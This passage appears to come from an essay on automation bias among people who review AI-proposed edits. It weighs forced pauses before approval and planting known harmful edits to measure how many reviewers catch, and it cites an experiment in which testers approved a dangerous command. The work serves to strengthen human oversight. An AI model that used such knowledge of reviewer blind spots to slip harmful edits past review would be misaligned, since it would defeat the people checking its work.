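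**Forced pauses** have weaker support. The nearest evidence is the "Verify" label in Skitka's simulator, which appeared with every instruction and had no effect. A delay before the approve button becomes active might work better because reviewers can't skip it, but they can spend it looking at another window. Requiring them to open a regressed case and say whether the new answer is acceptable would at least give them something specific to check during the pause.

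Planting errors is the best way to test whether any of these remedies works. If a team mixes 50 known harmful edits into a few months of proposals, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate should stop about 30 of them, and one with a 20% rate about ten. That difference is much easier to notice than a two-point difference in the approval rate. The team should also count the good edits the reviewer rejects, because someone who has just fallen for a planted error may start rejecting everything, which would be consistent with research on algorithm aversion.

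It is less clear that planted errors keep people attentive. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid made more mistakes followed fewer of its wrong instructions, but this is only a correlation. Planted edits should resemble real failures, such as a sensible-looking procedure that breaks cases on a held-out test, because edits that are too obvious would teach reviewers to look for the wrong things. The deployment software also has to block their release, even if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt its testers saw, so the 910 people who approved a dangerous command did no damage.
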